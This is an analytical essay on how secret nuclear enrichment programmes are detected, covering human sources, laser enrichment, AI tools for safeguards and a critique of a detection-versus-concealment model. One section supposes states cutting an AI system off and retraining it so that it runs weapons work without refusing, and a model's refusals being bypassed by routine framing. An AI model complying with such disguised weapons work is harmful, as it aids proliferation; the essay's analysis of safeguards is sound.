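The National Academies reviewed how the United States learned of foreign nuclear programmes. The table adds later cases and two Iranian sites: the underground plant at Fordow (Reuters, *New laser technology stirs nuclear bomb proliferation fears*) and a laser research site (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2005).

| Programme or site | What gave it away |
|---|---|
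| Soviet production sites | Many sources combined, from secret technical collection to published literature |
| China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou | Satellite and aerial photographs |
| Israel's reactor at Dimona | Photographs of its construction in the late 1950s |
| North Korea's Yongbyon reactor | Satellite images of construction, then steam from its cooling tower |
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Intelligence on some sites, then inspections after the 1991 war |
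| Libya's centrifuge programme | Intelligence agencies uncovered its suppliers |
| Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz | An Iranian opposition group announced it in 2002 |
| Iran's laser site at Lashkar Ab'ad | The same opposition group announced it |
| Iran's centrifuge plant at Fordow | Western intelligence agencies spotted it, and Iran disclosed it in 2009 |
| North Korea's Yongbyon centrifuge hall | North Korea showed it to an American visitor in 2010 |

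Photographs and heat worked well for finding reactors and diffusion plants. Centrifuge plants have been harder to find, and finding them often depended on people or suppliers. Satellites had watched Yongbyon since the 1980s, but it was a visitor, the Stanford University nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, who reported the centrifuge plant there. Deccan Herald quotes his report that he had expected a few small groups of centrifuges but found a modern plant. His hosts said it held 2,000 machines.

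Even after analysts suspect a site, they can remain unsure of its purpose for years. When the Institute for Science and International Security (2018) published information about Kangsong, a possible second North Korean enrichment plant, government experts were still debating what it was.

The National Academies were nevertheless confident in 2005 that a secret weapons programme would very probably be caught early. They pointed out that in every known case, the United States had learned of the programme well before the country had a weapon. But the known cases leave out any plant that nobody found. The standard for early detection is also generous, since Iran's enrichment work meets it because inspectors reached Natanz before the plant had made significant amounts of HEU, although Iran had by then kept the work secret for more than 15 years.

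Their confidence also depends on assuming a whole programme, with mines, chemical plants and at least several hundred people, in a world where states declare all their nuclear facilities and accept inspections of suspicious sites. They largely agreed with Kemp about sensors, concluding that sensors alone could not reliably detect secret centrifuge plants over large areas at reasonable cost. Automation could remove many of the people and purchases that their more optimistic judgement relies on, but the programme would still need uranium.

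### Laser enrichment as a test

Laser enrichment may soon show how much a plant's smaller size affects whether it can be found. The method uses light precisely tuned to affect molecules containing uranium-235 slightly more than the others, so equipment can separate them. The leading version is SILEX, an Australian process that the company Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) wants to use in the United States.

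*The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant smaller than a basketball court could make about 30 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. NTI contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres, but those plants do far more enrichment because they supply power reactors.

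For the same output, the difference is smaller. A basketball court covers about 420 square metres, less than half of what the National Academies' figures imply for a centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity a year. Kemp's gymnasium works out at only about 120 square metres for each weapon a year. These figures are rough, but they suggest that lasers would save space for a state with mediocre centrifuges, though perhaps not for one with the best.

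A summary by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016) says that the study behind the basketball-court estimate also found that a laser plant might need less energy and skill. It called the assessment preliminary and said the results showed that a formal public assessment was needed. There is still little public evidence. *SILEX*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls for a similar assessment and notes that outsiders have done little to verify GLE's claims about energy use.

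The American government had an earlier chance to examine the risk, when GE Hitachi was developing SILEX and applied for a licence. According to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, neither the regulator nor the executive branch considered proliferation. GE Hitachi wrote its own assessment, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

According to CSIS, inspectors know the signs of a centrifuge plant, such as its size, electrical load and layout, but a laser plant would lack many of them. Purchases would also be harder to interpret, because hospitals, laboratories and manufacturers buy lasers too. The uranium supply would change much less, because SILEX laser enrichment uses the same uranium gas as centrifuges, so a producer would still need a conversion plant and tonnes of feed.

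Laser enrichment remains difficult. NTI says it demands highly specialised expertise and that the difficulty of obtaining powerful enough lasers would probably still stop many states. CSIS considers the barriers prohibitive for terrorist groups. Iran's laser programme had enriched only milligrams of uranium when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described it. In 2012 Kemp told Reuters that laser enrichment was "particularly suited for nuclear proliferation". Olli Heinonen, a former chief IAEA inspector, doubted at the time that an American plant would cause the technology to spread, because owners of such technology had become fairly good at protecting their secrets.

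Commercial progress has been slow. The NRC licensed a laser plant in North Carolina in September 2012, but low uranium prices stalled the project and the licence ended in January 2021. GLE finished a large-scale demonstration in 2025. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed the company to build a $1.76 billion plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

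The Paducah plant would first process old tails from the government's diffusion plants. Fakti's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* gives the plant's licensed capacity as up to 6 million SWU a year, with enrichment limited to 8 per cent. GLE aims to start production by the end of 2030 but has not made a final decision to invest. After decades of research, the United States still has no commercial laser enrichment plant. If AI shortened such research, plants could become smaller and harder to recognise even without robots to build them.

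### The industry around the plant

A plant built by automated factories could also be found through the signatures of those factories. Their robots need power, spare parts, somewhere to work, and metals and chemicals that somebody has to produce. A small centrifuge plant draws about 30 kilowatts, far less than the industry that made its machines would use.

A producer that made its own special metal instead of buying it would leave fewer records with suppliers. But it would also need ore, furnaces and a way to dispose of the waste, so more of its operation would be visible in satellite images.

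Analysts could see a factory without knowing what it is for. A large robotic complex would stand out in a country with little industry, and other governments might ask why it was there. In the United States or China it would be one of many, and rapid industrial growth would make the search harder. If analysts screen 10,000 buildings that could hold an enrichment plant and wrongly suspect one in a thousand, they have about ten false leads to investigate. If the number of buildings then doubles every year for five years, they have about 320 false leads, while a single secret plant still adds only one correct lead.

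A state with a large civilian industry could use factories that no longer drew outsiders' attention. To avoid outside suppliers, a company or an AI system would first have to build or take control of a similar industry. This could take years, and the industry would occupy far more land than the enrichment plant.

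## What intelligence is lost when no people work in the plant?

Foreign governments have often relied on people, including employees, officials, suppliers and exiles, to learn what a suspicious site was for or whether it worked. An automated plant would have fewer such people, and how much intelligence was lost would depend on whether robots replaced the ones who would have shared information.

### A technician and a minister

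Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre from November 1976 to October 1985. The United States had known about the reactor since its construction. But *Revealed*, The Sunday Times' account of his evidence, reported that Israel separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in a plant hidden beneath a little-used building. Vanunu secretly took about sixty photographs there on two consecutive nights in September 1985. Israeli agents kidnapped him before the story appeared on 5 October 1986, and he received an 18-year prison sentence after a secret trial.

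In *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021) report broad agreement that Vanunu's information was genuine, but they think the newspaper's estimate of 40 kg of plutonium a year was about twice the true figure. Vanunu had noted how many pieces of plutonium metal the plant made each week, but some may have contained old plutonium that Israel was reworking for new weapons, and he might not have known the difference. His other notes were detailed enough for researchers to recalculate the plant's output 35 years later, which they could not have done from overhead photographs.

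General Hussein Kamel knew less about daily operations but had far more authority. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries. He defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995, and much of what the world then learned came from the Iraqi government. Four days later Iraq invited the IAEA to Baghdad, claiming that Kamel had ordered officials to withhold information. In talks from 17 to 20 August, Iraqi officials disclosed a crash programme to make a bomb, which had begun soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

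Iraq had made excuses for its missing records. According to the United Nations (1995), it now handed over hundreds of thousands of pages, including papers on its centrifuge work. Officials took inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm and claimed they had only just found the documents there. The journalist Robin Wright told PBS that many inspectors had previously thought Iraq had given up most of its weapons.

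UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records Kamel's interview on 22 August with the UN commission that was searching Iraq for banned weapons. He confirmed the inspectors' suspicion that Rashdiyah was the main centrifuge site, which Iraqi officials were still concealing. But he denied the crash programme that Baghdad had admitted a few days earlier. His defection mattered largely because Saddam Hussein could not know what he would say. A government with an automated plant would still face that danger as long as it had ministers who could defect.

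### Who found Natanz?

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group may only have repeated what governments already knew. According to *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012), the United States had reportedly briefed the IAEA nearly three months earlier.

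The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis goes further in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He cites reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that American analysts had suspected both sites for about a year, based on satellite images and information about purchases. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to the exiles, who then got the details wrong. They described Natanz as a nuclear fuel production site, but Iran was building an enrichment plant there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports another widely held belief, that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence.

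None of these accounts rules out an earlier human source. Lewis suspects that American knowledge of Iran's programme came partly from Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in A. Q. Khan's smuggling network whom the CIA had reportedly recruited. If Lewis is right, a human source did help expose Natanz, but as a supplier rather than an employee at the site.

Publicity made the information more useful, whoever supplied it. Several governments had privately briefed the IAEA about possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s, but inspectors could not visit a suspected site without Iran's cooperation. The press conference led to one of the most intensive inspections in the agency's history. It also gave independent analysts somewhere to look, and a guest on FDD's podcast *The Iran Breakdown* (2025) recalled that they quickly found the site near Arak.

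### Inside the Khan network

Human sources had their clearest success among dealers in nuclear equipment. *Case Study: Libya*, part of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission, compares what American intelligence agencies believed about Libya with what inspectors later found. It calls the penetration of Khan's network of dealers "invaluable" and finds that technical intelligence contributed little to assessments of Libya's nuclear programme.

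By 2000 the agencies knew that the network was sending centrifuge technology to Libya. In October 2003 the *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya when American and European authorities diverted it to an Italian port. That December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The commission considered the seizure a critical factor in that decision, although slow progress on the weapon may have been another. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, also credits intelligence with making access to Libya's secret programmes possible.

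Public accounts of how the CIA got inside the network come mostly from people with an interest in the story:

- James Lawler, a former CIA officer, recalled in The Tribune that his teams set up front companies that looked like real suppliers and waited for buyers to approach them.
- The CIA paid Urs Tinner, his brother and his father $10 million over four years, according to unnamed officials in a New York Times report relayed by Dawn.
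- Urs Tinner claimed in a Swiss documentary that he had told American intelligence about the shipment to Libya, as Dawn also reported. A CIA spokesman refused to discuss his case.
- A Libyan source thought that Khan's trusted aide, B. S. A. Tahir, had also been an informant, according to a Time report cited by Arms Control Wonk (2007). Nobody has publicly confirmed this.

The inspections in Libya are firmer evidence because they confirmed what the agencies had believed about its equipment. They also exposed a serious mistake in a 2001 American estimate, which had moved the earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to an unrealistic 2007. The commission found that analysts often assumed a country could use whatever it had bought. An engineer inside Libya's programme might have told them how badly the work was going, which they could not learn from shipping records.

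### Sources who misled

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who fled in 1994, told a Carnegie Endowment audience in 2000 that Iraq's nuclear effort had continued after the 1991 war with some success. Kamel had already told UNSCOM that Hamza was "a professional liar" who had been useless at his job. The inspectors had also received a supposedly Iraqi document that they connected with Hamza, and both they and Kamel judged it a fake.

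The same commission recounts in *Case Study: Iraq* that in October 2002 American agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could assemble a device by the end of the decade. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no revived programme. Hamza's claims were one of many influences on the debate, but the case shows how a real insider can be wrong about events after he leaves.

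Curveball, the most notorious Iraqi defector, made claims about biological weapons, but a defector could mislead nuclear intelligence in the same way. American officials circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the CIA could not question him directly. His central claims proved false.

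Lord Butler's official British review of the intelligence on Iraq, excerpted in Fox News' *Raw Data*, found that checks after the war had cast doubt on a high proportion of the human sources. According to the security think tank BASIC (2018), a US Senate report criticised information from defectors, but Butler did not consider reliance on exiles a major cause of the weaknesses in Britain's intelligence.

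Losing human sources therefore means losing some false alarms along with the true ones. But it also means losing insiders who can expose a false alarm by contradicting another insider, as Kamel contradicted Hamza.

### How the number of people affects the chance of a leak

Published staffing figures give a rough idea of how many people in a programme could be recruited as informants or might report it out of conscience. The wartime Oak Ridge plant had a staff of 12,000. The National Academies put the minimum for a complete secret programme at several hundred, and Kemp puts the staff of a small modern centrifuge plant at a few dozen. No comparable figure exists for a fully automated plant, so the table below assumes five people.

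Suppose that n people know about a programme, and that each has the same chance p of exposing it before it has made enough material for a weapon. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured p, so the table uses three illustrative values.

| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
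| 500 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 36 | 4% | 17% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

At the middle value, automating only a 36-person enrichment plant reduces the chance of a leak from 17 to 2 per cent, while automating the whole 500-person programme reduces it from 92 to 2 per cent. Most of the intelligence would therefore be lost by automating the mines, chemical plants and workshops around the enrichment plant.

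The calculation assumes that everyone knows enough to recognise the programme, has somebody to tell, and will be believed. Real programmes divide up the work so that most employees know only their own part, which leaves fewer useful potential informants than employees. Suppliers such as the Tinners add to that number, because they know important things without being employees.

The most doubtful assumption is that each person decides independently whether to talk. Employees of one programme live under the same government, fear the same police and may share the same patriotism. Suppose there is an even chance that a state controls its staff so tightly that nobody talks, and that otherwise each person has a 1 per cent chance of talking. The average chance per person is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of a leak from 500 people falls from 92 to about 50 per cent. For 36 people it falls only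 from 17 to 15 per cent. If people's decisions are linked, large programmes are less likely to leak than the table shows, and automation removes less intelligence.

Iraq's experience partly supports this correction. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes a vast programme that used magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Its discovery was the biggest shock of the inspections after the 1991 war. The programme must have employed many people, but this did not guarantee a timely warning. Links between people can also produce more leaks, since one defector may encourage others or name colleagues whom an intelligence agency can approach.

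### Reporting by citizens

Some arms-control proposals include societal verification, in which citizens and employees would report suspected treaty violations, ideally with legal protection and a safe way to contact inspectors. Reports could come from sites that inspectors do not know about, and the system would cost little compared with covering a country in sensors.

The evidence that whistleblowing by employees would expose a secret enrichment plant is weak. Vanunu is the closest example, but Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it. His punishment would discourage others, and Israel still operates the Dimona reactor despite his disclosures. Kamel was a powerful official fleeing his government, so his case is weak evidence of what an ordinary employee would do.

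Automation would remove the employees who understand the plant best. People outside could still notice trucks, guards or a closed-off valley, but might have no reason to connect these with uranium. In a country full of automated factories, a building that nobody enters would not seem strange.

### People and records that remain

Somebody would still have to approve and fund an automated programme. A government would probably have to tell a few ministers and security officials, and a company would have owners or managers. These people might know the programme's purpose better than a technician would. Kamel's defection is good evidence that such people can break with a ruler, though one case is weak evidence of how often they do.

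A security service that cannot follow 500 employees might also be able to follow five constantly, so p could fall along with n. But each of the five might have access to nearly everything. Vanunu needed two nights to photograph parts of one plant. Urs Tinner left Malaysia with a hard disk of technical drawings, according to Ron Suskind's account, summarised by Arms Control Wonk (2006). An automated plant's computers could hold its designs, production records and fault reports together, and one person might copy them all.

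Iraq's records survived even though the state tried to hide them. Kamel told UNSCOM that staff had taken documents home and that soldiers were hiding computer disks containing nuclear information. This is strong evidence that a large programme leaves records, but weaker evidence that outsiders will get them in time. Iraq handed over its papers only after it had lost a war and accepted inspections, and after Kamel had defected.

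Suppliers give intelligence agencies a better way to gather intelligence, as long as the programme buys something abroad. A front company could sell robots or software as easily as centrifuge parts. The Khan case shows that this can work over several years, but it is poor evidence about a state that makes its own equipment.

Outsiders might still be able to get into an unstaffed plant through its software. Montgomery writes that knowledge of the centrifuges Khan had supplied helped other states sabotage Iran's enrichment, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. Stuxnet shows that outsiders can get malicious software into a guarded enrichment plant. But its makers already knew which plant to attack, so it does not show that hacking would find an unknown one. A more automated plant would depend more on its software, so a successful intrusion would do more damage and might reveal more.

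### AI systems that refuse or report

The AI systems that replaced the staff might also refuse to do the work. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but a model running a plant might receive only routine requests about pumps and repairs, and its operators could say the plant was civilian.

Copies of an AI model would also be more likely than human employees to all comply or all refuse. Employees decide individually, even if fear affects them all, whereas 500 copies of one model given the same instructions would tend to make the same choice. Suppose each worker had a 0.5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance of at least one refusal would be 92 per cent among 500 people deciding independently, but only 0.5 per cent among 500 copies that always agreed. If the model did refuse, however, the whole workforce would stop at once, which no single human employee could bring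 about.

Reporting a weapons programme would be harder for an AI system than refusing to work on it, because the system would have to recognise the programme, reach somebody outside it and persuade them that the report was true. A company that hosted the model could look for suspicious activity without relying on the model's judgement, as Anthropic does with its nuclear filter. An AI informant could also raise false alarms, as that filter has, so its reports would need independent checking, as those of the human informant Curveball did.

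There is no public case of an AI system exposing a secret nuclear plant or refusing to run one, so the evidence for either safeguard is much weaker than the evidence for human informants. Both safeguards would also be easy to lose. A state that ran a model on its own computers could cut the model off from the outside world and try to train it not to refuse. The state would need engineers to do this, though, and they would know that someone wanted an AI system that would run a factory without questioning its purpose.

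## Does AI help detection more than concealment?

An automated plant would have few employees who could reveal it, so outsiders would depend more on cameras, satellites and records. These sources produce far more data than analysts can examine, and AI already helps search some of it. Most of the measured gains come from monitoring sites that inspectors already know about, which is easier than finding secret ones.

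### Video from declared sites

The clearest result comes from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Cameras record activity inside nuclear installations between inspections, and inspectors in Luxembourg review thousands of hours of footage. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new AI tool cut the number of events needing close review over six months from 700 to 11 and still found everything relevant. Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU.

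The objects that matter in these images differ from site to site, and no ready-made model could recognise them. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes training a separate model for each camera and area of interest. A general image-recognition system does most of the processing, and a small added program learns to sort that camera's pictures into relevant and irrelevant. Because labelling pictures takes inspectors a long time, the software chooses the examples it would learn most from for them to label, then copies those labels to similar images.

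The 98 per cent figure measures how much viewing the tool saves. It is weaker evidence about whether the tool would miss a diversion, because inspectors have hardly any real diversions to test it on. In a test with 11 relevant events, a tool that misses one event in five on average would still find all 11 about 9 per cent of the time.

A US national laboratory has tried a more flexible method that lets reviewers search footage by typing a description of what they want to find. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, report that the software processed images from a training exercise overnight and that participants liked the results. This suggests demand for the tool but doesn't show how accurate it is.

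Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025. All of them are in places where a state has let the agency install them. Faster review of their footage can help find a secret plant only indirectly, by freeing inspectors to look elsewhere.

### Satellite images and open sources

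Satellites can take images elsewhere, and the IAEA uses many more of these images than it used to. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) counts 556 in 2017, 1,951 in 2019 and 1,768 in 2023. Xinhua reports that the number had passed 2,800 by 2025.

The main automated method compares two satellite images of the same place and marks the changes. This works well for new construction at a known site. Finding an unknown plant is harder, because software needs labelled examples to learn from and there are few images of secret nuclear plants. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* reports that experts at a January 2025 workshop advised the agency to build its own tests of satellite analysis under safeguards conditions. Until such tests exist, nobody can say how much AI raises the chance of finding a hidden plant.

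Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers used satellite pictures to find 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. But silos are large holes dug in open ground, so finding them is little evidence that anyone would notice centrifuges in an ordinary-looking building. In work at an earlier stage, researchers at the University of Sharjah have developed an AI system that could help monitor nuclear material, according to Green Savers' *Inteligência artificial poderá ajudar inspetores da ONU a detetar enriquecimento de urânio* (2026).

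AI can also sort through shipping records, company registers and scientific papers. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* argues that smugglers who set up front companies and forge documents still leave traces in public data, and that machine learning can help find them. The IAEA has tested software that predicts which new documents are relevant and sorts them by stage of nuclear production. These methods would work best against programmes that buy what they need abroad. If automation let states make more of it at home, there would be less trade evidence to find, even if the tools for analysing it improved.

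AI can also make the evidence less reliable. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could use it to forge satellite images, either to hide its own activity or to incriminate another country, though they add that AI can help spot the forgeries. The workshop participants thought that current language models inevitably give some plausible but false answers. They concluded that AI could not replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

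Better analysis also can't make up for a refusal to let inspectors in. After the 2025 airstrikes, Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to the damaged sites. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without declarations and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that inspectors had visited each undamaged facility at least once since June 2025. The damaged sites were among the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, but satellite images could not establish what had happened to the material there.

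### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog try to work out what happens if concealment and detection improve at different speeds. Their model gives each side an index. P(t) stands for a proliferator's ability to avoid detection at time t, and D(t) for the rest of the world's ability to detect a secret programme. The Relative Advantage Index is the difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the detectors begin 30 points ahead. Allison and Herzog chose these unitless values to reflect a common view that detectors have the advantage today.

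The proliferator's index rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then levelling off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is 0.23 a year in the "limited AI" scenario, 0.33 in "disruptive AI" and 1.19 in "transformative AI". Without the ceiling, these rates would double P every 36, 25 and 7 months. Allison and Herzog expect smooth growth because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons.

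Allison and Herzog model detection as improving in steps, because governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis. In the ordinary case, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7, ending at 59. They compare these gains with the introduction of swipe sampling and routine high-resolution satellite images. Their "moonshot" case, a large investment, adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 each in years 3 and 6, so D ends at 82.

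The gap between the indexes determines the chance of catching a secret attempt to build a weapon:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(κ·RAI))

The chance of detection never falls below 0.1, however far ahead the proliferator gets. The parameter κ sets how sharply that chance falls as the proliferator gains ground. It is 0.4 with ordinary detectors and 0.6 after the large investment.

Allison and Herzog also set the model's rate of such attempts at 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. They estimate it in two ways. First, about ten advanced countries could build a weapon but have not, and a 0.5 per cent annual chance for each adds up to 0.05. Second, two secret programmes that began after 1991 came to light in the 34 years to 2024, which is about 0.06 a year. The second method counts only discovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

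Multiplying the attempt rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up over ten years, gives R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade:

R(10) = ∫ (attempt rate) × (1 − chance of detection) dt, from year 0 to year 10

The chance of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e^(−R). An R of 0.40, for example, means a 33 per cent chance.

In a further version, states become bolder as detection falls behind. Allison and Herzog call this opportunism. The attempt rate rises gradually, towards four times its normal level, as the proliferator's lead passes about 40 points:

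Attempt rate = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1(RAI − 40)))]

The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| AI scenario | Ordinary upgrades | Large investment | Ordinary upgrades, with opportunism | Large investment, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

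Large investment in detection almost eliminates the risk under limited AI and halves it under disruptive AI, but has little effect under transformative AI. With opportunism, transformative AI leads to a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk from moderate progress in AI, but that fast progress would require other measures.

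### Why detection loses in the model

The chance of detection changes very quickly when the proliferator's index (P) and the detectors' index (D) are close. Detectors catch about 98 per cent of attempts when D is 10 points ahead, but about 12 per cent when P is 10 points ahead. Nearly every attempt fails while P is below D, and once P is above D, undetected attempts accumulate at 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. Multiplying the number of years in which P leads by 0.045 reproduces the published results almost exactly.

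| Scenario | Year in which P overtakes D | Years ahead in the decade | Years × 0.045 | Published R(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Limited, large investment | 10.3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive, large investment | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Transformative, large investment | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

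Without opportunism, R(10) cannot exceed 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45, its value if the proliferator led from the first day. The 0.40 for transformative AI is already close to that maximum, so even infinitely fast AI could add only 0.05. The 0.40 mostly reflects the assumed attempt rate and floor.

The table also shows why the large investment helps so little under transformative AI. The investment delays the point where P overtakes D by about four months, and the later upgrades arrive after P is already ahead. Allison and Herzog note that when growth is steep, making an upgrade two years earlier helps more than doubling its size does. In their fastest scenario, an upgrade in year 3 is too late at either size, because P has reached 105 by then and D is still in the fifties.

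The proliferator eventually takes the lead because Allison and Herzog assume that P levels off at 120 and D stops at 59 or 82. With those limits, P overtakes D at any positive growth rate, and AI only affects when. Even the near-zero risk under limited AI with large investment depends on ending the calculation at ten years. They correctly write that the detectors stay ahead for the decade, but by their formula P passes 82 about four months later. Extending the calculation to fifteen years, with no further upgrades, would raise the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.003 to about 0.2.

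Allison and Herzog tested other ceilings for P, from 100 to 140, but all of them are above the best detectors' score of 82, so no test included a case in which detectors finish ahead. They describe the ceiling as a stand-in for limits on materials and throughput, which do constrain real nuclear programmes. But in the model, a programme at the ceiling is still 38 points ahead of the best detectors, whereas in practice a programme that needed more uranium and more machines would usually become easier to find.

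P also combines things that AI might improve quickly with things it might not improve at all. AI capabilities that double every seven months could shorten design work at a similar pace, but a weapon would still need the same amount of uranium. A single index that follows the speed of AI progress therefore probably exaggerates how quickly a whole programme could become undetectable.

### Mistakes and doubtful settings

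Equation 2, the paper's first formula for the chance of detection, has the wrong sign. As printed, it makes detection more likely as the proliferator's lead grows, and it gives detectors practically no chance at the starting gap of 30 points in their favour. Equation 5, which adds the floor, has the correct sign, and the published results agree with it. The error is repeated in an appendix formula and is confusing, but it does not affect the main numbers.

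Allison and Herzog's claim about the floor is more misleading. They write that raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. But once the proliferator is well ahead, that change only reduces the share of attempts that escape from 0.90 to 0.85, or by about 6 per cent. Halving the risk would take a floor of 0.55. The results in their appendix also contradict the claim, since lowering the floor from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the risk there by only about a quarter, as the formula implies.

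The floor represents the leaks, accidents and lucky finds that occur despite good concealment. In the model, losing all of them would raise R(10) under transformative AI only from 0.40 to about 0.45. Human sources contributed much more than that to uncovering Libya's programme. A floor of 0.5 would lower R(10) to about 0.22, but nobody has measured whether that floor or the model's is more accurate.

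The model also gives detectors only one chance to catch each attempt, based on the balance when it starts. A real programme takes years. If detectors had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a programme in each of five years, they would find 41 per cent of programmes, even with no other advantage. *Improvement of Nuclide Detection through Graph Spectroscopic Analysis Framework* (2025) uses machine learning to separate radioactive signals from background, and research of this kind might raise the yearly chance a little.

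Allison and Herzog say they chose κ to match an IAEA target of about 90 per cent detection, but at the starting gap Equation 5 gives more than 99.99 per cent. Detection falls to 90 per cent only when the detectors' lead has shrunk to about 5 points. The model's almost perfect starting detection rate is hard to reconcile with the fact that Iran kept its enrichment work secret for more than 15 years. The IAEA target also concerns diversion of significant amounts of material, and success at guarding known stocks is poor evidence about finding unknown plants.

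The results with opportunism are less secure than the others. The printed formula gives about 1.3 for transformative AI with ordinary upgrades and 0.42 for disruptive AI, but the published figures are 1.44 and 0.36, which fit a curve twice as steep, with 0.2 in place of 0.1. The order of the scenarios is the same either way. The larger uncertainty is the fourfold rise in attempts, which Allison and Herzog say is based on plausibility, not precedent. They chose it to represent two or three additional states starting secret programmes. Relatively few states have pursued weapons since enrichment became cheap, which suggests that many governments would not respond this way, though few of those governments could have counted on staying hidden.

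Allison and Herzog acknowledge most of these limits. They say the model is meant to structure thinking, that decisions to build a bomb are not independent events, and that the attempt rate leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. Their online version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), includes a note that it is not a forecast. The Society for Risk Analysis gave the paper a Best Paper award for 2025, according to Herzog's *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* (2025). The paper mainly shows how much could depend on the timing of detection upgrades, and its figures should not be quoted as probabilities of real events.

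### If detection grows with AI too

In the model, AI speeds up concealment continuously, but detection improves only when governments act. The results change a great deal if detection also improves continuously. The table shows the transformative scenario without opportunism, with D starting at 50 and growing at the same rate as P.

| Assumption about detection | Expected undetected attempts in ten years |
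|---|---|
| Ordinary upgrades, ending at 59 (published) | 0.40 |
| Large investment, ending at 82 (published) | 0.39 |
| Smooth growth to 120, the same ceiling as P | 0.13 |
| Smooth growth to 120, starting two years late | 0.30 |
| Smooth growth to 140 | almost 0 |
| Smooth growth to 140, starting two years late | 0.12 |

These ceilings are as arbitrary as the originals, but they show that the pessimistic result depends on leaving AI out of the detectors' growth curve. When both sides have the same ceiling, a two-year delay more than doubles the risk. If detectors have the higher ceiling, the problem is temporary, because they regain the lead in the fourth year.

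Some evidence favours the stepwise assumption. The IAEA's use of satellite images hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, then rose by nearly 60 per cent in two years. Allison and Herzog note that useful software can go unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty, companies protect commercial secrets and agencies check that it works. The IAEA workshop listed computing equipment, money and information security as constraints. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists analytical tools that use AI among the capabilities for which the agency seeks funding.

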